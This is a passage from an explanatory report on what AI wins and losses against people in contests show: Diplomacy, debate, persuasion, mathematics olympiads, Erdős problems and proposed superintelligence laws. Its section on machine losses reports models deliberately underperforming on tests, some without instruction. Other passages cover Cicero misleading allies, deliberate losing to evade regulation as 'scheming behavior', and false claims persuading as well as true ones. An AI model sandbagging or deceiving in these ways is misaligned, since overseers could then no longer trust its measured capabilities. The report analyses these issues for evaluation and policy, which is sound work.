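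Players suspected that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. However, in messages between people, they correctly spotted only five lies. So the critics' examples show that Cicero could mislead its allies, but there is no good evidence that it did so more often than people do.

### General language models at Diplomacy

Cicero needed years of specialised research, but researchers have since tried general language models at Diplomacy. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tested several on a minimal single-player version, and only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o could finish it. A few months later, *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presented software that lets an ordinary language model play the full game, including negotiation, without extra training. Larger models did best, and smaller ones played adequately.

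*DipLLM* (2025) trained a language model specifically for Diplomacy. In its tests, one program played against six copies of another, and the players couldn't send messages. Cicero was among the programs tested. These studies compare programs with each other, so they don't show how a general model would do against strong human players. No one appears to have published a large test against such players with the models of 2026.

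### Project Debater

In formal debate, an audience or a panel of judges chooses the winner. In February 2019, IBM's Project Debater faced Harish Natarajan, a European debating champion and world championship grand finalist, in San Francisco. The system found arguments in a collection of 400 million articles and delivered them in a synthetic voice. According to MPR News (2019), each side received the motion, that governments should subsidise preschool, 15 minutes before the debate. Project Debater argued for it.

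Carville and Kahn (2019), in *IBM's AI 'Miss Debater' Was Strong on Facts, Short on Emotion*, report that the audience declared Natarajan the winner after a 25-minute exchange, and Fortune (2019) calls it a narrow win. But VentureBeat (2019) reports that more than half the audience said Project Debater had enriched their knowledge of the subject, while about 20% said so of Natarajan, and it judged the two roughly level at changing minds. The winner therefore depended on which question the organisers asked the same audience. A single debate on one motion would have been weak evidence in any case.

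### Debate champions and canvassers in 2026

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran a much larger test, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The preprint first appeared in June 2026, and a later revision added a follow-up from September. Three of the four studies measured opinions on ten British policy proposals. Each participant rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI who argued for it, and then rated it again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. As a baseline, some participants chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

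The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals by vote, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also recruited members of the public and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. To find the most persuasive members of the public, they ran a tournament with 1,154 people and kept roughly the top tenth. The AI models came from several companies and were instructed to persuade by providing information.

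| Human persuaders | Number | Gain in agreement over baseline (points) | AI's lead (points) | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Best performers in the tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

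Luck can't explain these leads, since each group held about 1,000 conversations. It is harder to rule out that some individual was as good as the AI, because each person in the first three groups held only about 8 to 18 conversations. But the highest estimate for any individual was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

During eight hours of coaching, the debaters practised against the AI, reviewed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and could see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation but gained only 1.0 point, which is within the margin of error. They trailed the AI in the same study by 6.0 points before coaching and by 4.1 afterwards.

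The AI's advantage depended on how much it could write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The limits also cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. This is a correlation, so something else about longer messages may have helped.

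As with AlphaStar's clicking speed, whether this advantage is unfair depends on the claim being tested. A company that wants to persuade people by text has no reason to slow its AI down. The evidence supports that AI is better than these experts at persuading strangers in a text conversation, but not that it chooses better arguments when both sides are limited to the same small amount of text. Hackenburg and colleagues add that they disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which may have slowed people who would normally paste in prepared answers.

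In the conversations that counted, the debaters and the AI also talked to participants separately, so the contest was closer to an olympiad than to a match. They faced each other only in practice, during the coaching. In a match, an opponent could have challenged the AI's 37 claims, and a panel of trained judges could have marked down the weak ones. The participants mostly couldn't spot weak claims themselves. Whether they thought a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Some of the AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others far less accurate, so judges who checked facts might have ranked the persuaders differently.

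The fourth study measured persuasion by donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. However, canvassers usually work face to face or by phone, and larger donations may be harder to get.

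The people persuaded were paid volunteers talking to strangers, so the results may not hold for people who would avoid such conversations, or for persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the experts they tested.

The result also depends on when the judges answer. In September 2026, five to ten months after the first three studies, the researchers asked the participants again. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI still led, but by only 1.5 points. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

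## Whether winning a contest shows skill at the real work

People value olympiads and programming contests as signs of ability in mathematics or software work. Anyone who infers that wider ability from a contest win assumes that the contest measures it, which can be false even if the machine won fairly and by a large margin.

### How developers can buy skill at one task

Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet explains that a developer who can supply unlimited prior knowledge or practice can get high skill at any number of tasks from a system that generalises poorly or not at all. Deep Blue's developers supplied prior knowledge by writing most of its evaluation function by hand.

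Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how hard the tasks are to generalise to. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at Go, one after ten million games and the other after a thousand. A match between them would end roughly even, but by Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent. It would also be more likely to play well if the rules changed.

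*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper, accepts that training data and prior knowledge can inflate results at chess or Go, but doubts that everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning. The disagreement hardly matters for Deep Blue, because Chollet's argument is about inferring general ability from chess, and calling Deep Blue superhuman at chess doesn't require that inference. It matters more for an olympiad, which people treat as a sample of a much larger subject.

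Researchers can measure learning separately from final skill. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents improved through experience at chess, Go and Hex, and estimates how much each had to spend to reach 90% of its total improvement. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached the highest level, but its results and those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol showed that final level and learning efficiency are distinct. The efficiency figures depend on the prices AI companies charge, so the paper does not present them as a general ranking.

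### From a test score to an ability

Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes a system's performance, how well it does on a particular test, from its capability, the underlying property that produces the result. A program that solves 80% of a set of mazes has a performance of 80%. Its capability might be the largest size of maze it can reliably solve. Switching to easier mazes would raise the percentage but not the capability.

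Burden treats evaluation as a form of prediction, because people test a system to find out how it will do elsewhere. A test that predicts well for people may not do so for machines. A pupil who solves six olympiad problems can almost certainly also read a textbook, notice when a question makes no sense and keep track of a project for a month, because these abilities usually come together in people. A machine may have one without the others. Burden also asks whether Deep Blue would have been "good at chess" if it could beat a world champion but lose to an amateur. KataGo has since become almost exactly such a case in Go, since it is stronger than top professionals but has lost to an amateur.

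An earlier dispute about language tests shows how a "superhuman" score can mislead. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten language-understanding tasks on which the best programs beat the human score in six. (NLU stands for natural language understanding.) The comparison was poor on the human side:

- On most tasks, people answered only a small part of the test, while programs answered all of it. For one task, people answered 3% of the questions.
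- The people were often crowdworkers, and those on one task earned an average of $3.60 an hour.
- Some official answers were wrong. One question marked "mass of the object" as true and "the object's mass" as false.

The programs could also score well by using shortcuts. One question-answering system scored 76% on a standard test but below 2% on questions where neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its training data. Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman language ability, but added that nobody had shown people to be better either.

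This is now out of date, since the programs they examined were specialised systems from 2023 or earlier and language models have improved greatly. Their criticism of the human comparison also applies much less to olympiads and programming contests, where skilled and motivated people attempt the same new problems as the machine. Their point about automatic scoring still applies, because researchers design tests that a computer can mark, and much of what people do with language, or in mathematics and software, is hard to mark that way.

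### What research adds to an olympiad problem

Olympiad contestants know that every problem has a solution and that a well-prepared pupil could find it within hours. Research mathematicians first have to choose a question and find out what others have already proved. They may then work for months without knowing whether an answer exists. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) draws a similar contrast and notes that the correctness of research proofs is hard to establish without expert review.

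In October 2025, three months after OpenAI's model scored gold at the olympiad, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, had listed them as "open" only because he did not know of a solution.

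In May 2026 OpenAI announced a disproof of a conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, a problem Erdős posed in 1946. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) treats such results as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research, but they don't show how often it can.

To measure that, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, asked Bloom to choose the 68 most interesting and difficult problems of the 652 still open on his site. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the test, which gave each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. The model had to write its proof in Lean so that a computer could check it. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, solved none.

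Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets. It solved three more problems at least once, and solved the original two in six out of six and four out of four attempts. Most of the other problems had two to five attempts each, 172 in all, and none succeeded. Astra seems to have been reliable on a few problems and had little chance on the rest.

Individual solutions cost between $47 and $1,384, but all the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. Most of the money went on problems that Astra couldn't solve. A mathematician who could tell in advance which problems were within reach would have saved nearly all of that money. Olympiads don't test this skill, because the organisers choose the problems.

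The 3% score may understate Astra's ability because writing a proof in Lean is a large task in itself. Epoch AI gives the unit-distance result as an example. The written proof took 18 pages and the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on.

### The October 2026 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the problems and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it published results on about 9% of them and claimed full solutions to about 6%. These shares may understate the model's success rate, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI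 Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

The table sets this release beside the olympiad and Epoch AI's benchmark.

| | 2026 olympiad | Epoch AI's Erdős problems | OpenAI's October release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 6, all with known solutions | 68, all open in August 2026 | about 4,000 |
| Who chose them | organisers | Bloom | OpenAI, perhaps with its model's help |
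| Solved | 6, by the best systems | 2 in the benchmark run, 5 in all attempts | 372 claimed, including partial results |
| Who checked | graders | Lean | Lean for about 42% |
| Failures | public for pupils, not for companies | public | not public |

About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. One of these results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the important zeros have real part 1/2, and OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that someone outside OpenAI has replicated the Lean check, and that the formal statement is unlikely to contain a mistake because it is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition. This result did not come from the procedure that produced most of the others, so it probably took much more computing.

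The results without Lean proofs are less certain. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one also affected the other two. It also revised 14 others. Errors can spread this way wherever one manuscript relies on another. Leech and colleagues point out that the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, one of the most important claims in the release, depends on two unconfirmed results from the same release. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

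AI judges can miss errors. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question in number theory that had been open for more than 55 years. Leading models checked an early draft twelve times and found nothing wrong, but a system called OSVerify then found an error. In each of eleven OpenAI preprints, OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake that the company's own review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the preprints' main conclusions still held after revision.

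### Whether the proof answers the question

A Lean check shows that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person still has to make sure that this statement means what the paper claims. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) notes that the formal version of one manuscript from the October release lacks a condition about dimension, a gap that OpenAI's documentation acknowledges. Specialists make such mistakes too. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) covers 50 published theorems. Its team wrote them in Lean and reviewed them by hand, and an AI audit then found errors in 11 of the Lean versions.

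OpenAI's best-known proof has a related problem. In September 2026 the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge found that parts of the Lean proof do not match the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem but the paper contains a different argument.

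The dispute over Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, is about what the problem requires. In October OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists in the strict mathematical sense, which would be half of another prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists checked the Lean statement and were satisfied that it matched the problem, though they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties of the theory. Olympiad organisers settle what a problem requires before the exam, but in research the experts may still be arguing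 about it after a computer has checked every step of a proof.

Mathematicians also want to understand why a result is true. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work, but that he did not know whether anyone understood it. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays his remarks in Russian, adds that nobody had yet verified the proof. Olympiad judges give no marks for helping others understand a subject, so a system can score 42 without that ability.

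It is unclear how much the model contributed to choosing the questions. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suggested the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed some of them, because they were so specific or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can do a part of research that contests leave out, though a list of 4,000 questions would still show little about how well it judges which ones matter.

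### Software with and without a judge

Programming contests have precisely defined tasks and an automatic judge, and entrants write a short program from scratch that they can then throw away. Professional programmers mostly change code that other people wrote, for users who may not know exactly what they want. A change can pass every test and still make later changes harder, and this may not become clear for months.

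Some large projects are closer to a contest. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved by conventional means. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the agents produced about 13 million lines of code in 11 days, and that by November Anthropic could do the same job in 30 hours. Experts accepted the result. The project was far longer than any contest and required agents to build on code that other agents wrote, so length and shared code alone no longer put a project beyond AI.

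But this project's goal was an exact statement that everyone agreed on, and Lean could reject a wrong step at once. Ordinary software work often lacks both advantages. Results can be worse when the target is less certain. Quanta reports that a May 2026 paper in which Meta claimed to have put 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean was full of errors. Putting a textbook into Lean means translating many definitions and statements, and Lean can't check whether a translation is faithful.

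Success in one field also doesn't guarantee a lead in another. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led on mathematics benchmarks and topped Epoch AI's overall index, but did not lead on software engineering. Benchmarks are tests, and most are judged automatically, so they can't settle how well a model does a programmer's job. But they do suggest that a model can be the best at hard, well-defined problems without being the best at software work. OpenAI's wins in the two AtCoder finals are evidence of the first ability.

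### General models and the closing gap

A contest win by a general-purpose model is better evidence of wider ability than Deep Blue's win was. IBM built Deep Blue for chess, and nobody could have used it for geometry, whereas companies report contest results from models that they did not build for those contests. OpenAI described its 2025 olympiad model as general-purpose, and GPT-5, a model sold to the public, solved 11 of the 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that OpenAI also described the model that solved the unit-distance problem as general-purpose.

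A win by a model not built for the contest is better evidence of skill at the real work, but how much better depends on what "not built for" means, and outsiders mostly have to rely on what the companies tell them. Google gave its 2025 olympiad model a collection of worked solutions, and Nvidia trained its entry specifically for programming contests. Chollet's argument also applies to general models, because a model trained on much of the world's published mathematics and code has enormous experience of both. But if that experience covers most of the work people want done, they may not care that the model needed so much of it.

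In mathematics, the gap between contests and research has narrowed quickly for problems already stated exactly that a proof would settle. The first widely accepted breakthrough came ten months after the 2025 olympiad. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that 17 of the 68 problems chosen in August had solutions by 29 October, many of them from OpenAI's release. The 2025 gold medals were therefore weak evidence that the models could already do research, but rapid progress towards it followed. One case doesn't show that contest wins generally predict success at real work.

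Another measure is how often mathematicians report using AI in their papers. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. Authors may not disclose all their AI use, but those who did found the models useful in their research.

None of this is a research contest between people and machines. A system that solves an open problem has outdone everyone who tried it, but that could mean specialists who worked on it for decades or almost nobody. In August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of OpenAI's most exciting results used recent ideas from other mathematicians without proper citation. The company had said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least ten years. Nobody has given a group of leading mathematicians the same 4,000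 problems and a comparable budget, so it is unknown how many they would have solved.

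## What it shows when the machine loses

A machine's loss to a person shows that the machine was less skilled only if a lack of skill caused the loss, and machines lose for other reasons too. People still beat machines in some contests, and the usual conclusion is that the machine has not yet reached the best human level. After Przemysław Dębiak beat OpenAI's model at the AtCoder optimisation final in July 2025, he wrote "Humanity has prevailed (for now!)", according to Understanding AI. His win showed that one version of the model, in one setup, scored lower than he did on one problem.

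Luck is one reason a stronger program can lose a game. A program that wins 90% of its games against a champion still has a 41% chance of losing at least one game in a five-game match, but it would lose three or more less than 1% of the time. Lee Sedol's single win over AlphaGo is therefore weak evidence against AlphaGo having a large lead, while a lost match would be much stronger evidence.

### Why machines lose

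Deep Blue lost its 1996 match largely because it played worse than Kasparov, who aimed for advantages too far ahead for its search to find. Such a loss is direct evidence against the claim that a machine is superhuman, but only for the version that played. Versions built months apart can differ a great deal. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Borys Minaiev said during the 2026 AtCoder finals that the company could not have solved most of the exact problems six months earlier.

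A machine can also lose because it has too little computing time. Fan Hui lost his formal match against AlphaGo 5–0 in October 2015, but he also played it in five much faster informal games and won two. Five games are too few to show that the pace was the cause, and Fan had less time as well. KataGo is a clearer case because without search it would usually lose to a champion, but those losses would not show how strong it is at 4,096 visits per move.

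A machine sometimes loses because the people running it set it up badly, as when Deep Blue lost a 1996 game without its opening book. For language models, the harness can decide the result. On the 2025 informatics olympiad, the smaller of Ficek and colleagues' two models scored 291 of 600 points without their harness and 468 with it. Only the second score was enough for a gold medal, so a contest that allowed only the bare model would have placed it far below pupils it could match with the harness.

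A machine that loses because it had too little time or a poor setup was not superhuman as entered. It may still be superhuman with more computing or a better harness, but someone has to test that.

Other losses are consistent with a machine being superhuman in ordinary play. Shin Jin-seo started with two extra stones when he beat KataGo in July 2026, so his win isn't evidence that he could beat it in an even game. The cyclic attack beats KataGo in even games by exploiting a known weakness, so it doesn't change how KataGo does against champions who play normally.

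A machine can also play below its ability on purpose. Many chess programs have a setting for this, and a club player who beats one at a beginner's level learns nothing about its full strength. Language models can do it without such a setting. In experiments published since 2024, some models deliberately scored lower on tests than they could have, in a few cases without being told to. There is no public evidence that a machine has lost a contest against people this way, but the score alone would not be enough to detect it.

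Further tests can often identify why the machine lost. After a competition with set problems, the developers can run the same machine on the same problems with more time or a different harness. A much better score shows that the original conditions held it back. A match is harder to repeat because the human has learned from it. Deliberate underperformance is the hardest cause to detect, since a system that hid its ability in the contest may do so again in the rerun.

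### How long human wins have lasted

The Scottish chess master David Levy bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7, then the strongest program, but lost 4–0 to Deep Blue's predecessor Deep Thought in 1989. The table compares that 11-year gap with later ones. The University of Warsaw gives the date of Dębiak's win, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI's win came about a year later.

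| Contest | Human win | Machine win | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess against Levy | 1978 | Deep Thought, 1989 | 11 years |
| Chess against the world champion | Kasparov, February 1996 | Deep Blue, May 1997 | 15 months |
| Heads-up no-limit poker | four professionals, May 2015 | Libratus, January 2017 | 20 months |
| AtCoder optimisation final | Dębiak, 16 July 2025 | OpenAI, 2026 | about a year |
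| Informatics olympiad | five pupils ahead of OpenAI, 2025 | Nvidia, August 2026 (unofficial) | about a year |

If a regulator had responded to each human win by certifying for two years that people were still better at the skill, in four of the five rows a machine would have won before the certificate expired. This doesn't mean that 80% of such certificates would fail, because the table includes only contests that a machine later won. It leaves out Harish Natarajan's 2019 debate win over IBM's system, for example, because there was no comparable rematch.

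Still, a certificate based on one event describes one version of a machine on one date. It should name the version, the computing power it used and the harness, and lapse when any of them changes. Certificates of machine superiority can also be wrong, as one issued in 2021 saying that no human could beat KataGo would have been, because humans could have beaten it with an attack that nobody yet knew about.

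### Laws that compare machines with people

Some proposals for regulating AI would make such judgments legally important. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) describes superintelligence as AI vastly more capable than humans.

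The institute's wording varies. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". The introduction to the *Statement on Superintelligence* describes companies' goal as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would meet Hardin's definition but fall well short of the introduction's description.

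Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that there is no single human level, because people differ too much in every kind of cognitive work and a machine may be far above them in some respects and far below in others. He defines "full" AGI as a system that can "perform essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above top human expert level", a standard no individual person meets.

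Aguirre proposes regulating AI systems in tiers, based on whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best and, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. Systems strong in only one property would face no requirements during training. Developers of systems strong in two would have to register them and, before release, pass independent audits and present a safety case, a documented argument that the risks are acceptably low. Systems strong in all three would need approval before training. Aguirre would prohibit systems above a certain amount of computing until an international agreement lifted the cap.

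In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The definition also includes systems that could easily be modified to reach that level. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considers the bill unlikely to pass, and The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both chambers' versions are in committee.

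These definitions would treat the same contest result differently. The AI systems that scored 42 at the 2026 mathematical olympiad tied with seven pupils. That matches human performance, so it would count towards the Sanders–Casar definition, but not towards one that requires outperforming all humans. The sponsors' summary also doesn't specify which humans are the standard. Many systems already exceed average adults at a wide range of tasks, but reaching the level of the best experts is much harder.

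### What a contest could contribute

A win over the best people shows that a machine is superhuman in one field. For a narrow program, that would largely establish what Aguirre calls strong intelligence. For a general model, or for a definition that refers to most cognitive tasks, regulators would need a list of tasks and a way of counting them. Contests with skilled competitors exist for only a small share of cognitive tasks.

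A loss can't show that a machine is below such a line, because a system could lose every game of Go and still outperform all humans at most tasks. Even within one field, the loss may come from a poor harness, and the Sanders–Casar definition would still cover a system that became strong enough after an easy modification. The phrase "all humans" is also a problem, because a developer could point to one amateur who wins with a trick like the cyclic attack and argue that the system does not outperform everyone. A legal definition would need to specify whether it means ordinary play.

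Using a contest to decide who falls under a law also gives developers a reason to lose. Aguirre proposes strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for harm done by highly capable, general and autonomous systems. Developers could claim an exemption for "weak" AI, roughly AI below human expert level at its intended tasks, and a defeat by experts would support that claim. Aguirre would require an agency or accredited auditor to approve the exemption, so a defeat alone would not be enough, but whoever reviewed the claim would have to work out why the system lost.

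Some rules don't compare AI with people. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would pause development of systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard. A developer couldn't avoid this limit by losing a contest, but the limit is based on the computing used in training, which is only a rough guide to skill.

The bill would also ban any system with a "precursor" trait, such as the capacity to automate AI research. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors said today's models can automate research, so the bill would outlaw systems already in use. This is a good objection to the wording if the sponsors want to ban only future systems. The trait doesn't depend on beating anyone, so a contest couldn't settle whether a system has it.

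### A contest designed as a threshold

A contest to decide whether a machine has surpassed the best humans would need several opponents. If the machine wins 15 of 20 games against one person, the 95% interval for its win rate starts just above 50%. The organisers might require at least 15 wins against each of ten leading players, to make sure that none of them is its equal. But a machine with a true win rate of 80% against each would pass only about 11% of the time, because it has about a one in five chance of falling short against each player. A machine with a 95% win rate would almost always pass. The organisers would have to decide whether to require a result on average or against every opponent, and set the number of games to match.

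The human players would also need time to prepare attacks and access to the version they will face. Organisers could hold two events and report them separately. One would test whether the machine is superhuman in ordinary play. In the other, players would spend months looking for weaknesses, with computer help and a prize for finding any. If they found none, that would support the claim that no human could win, without proving it.

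The organisers would have to state the computing limit and, ideally, test the machine at several levels. If its results were still improving sharply at the highest level, those results would understate what it could do with more computing power. A machine tested at only one limit could fall just below the threshold in the contest but exceed it after release, when users can give it more computing power.

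Advance registration in an olympiad stops companies from hiding failures, but when a win brings regulation, a company would prefer to hide its wins and enter a weaker version of its system. Registration would therefore have to cover the company's strongest system and its internal results, and an outside team would need to try to get a higher score from the system.

An earlier Senate bill includes some of these safeguards. LegiSletter's *S. 2938* describes a government testing programme with adversarial tests, third-party assessments and blind model evaluations, backed by fines of at least $1 million a day. The copy of the bill on Congress.wiki also defines "scheming behavior" as behaviour by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators. Deliberately losing a contest to avoid regulation seems to fit that definition, but testers would still have to distinguish it from an ordinary defeat.
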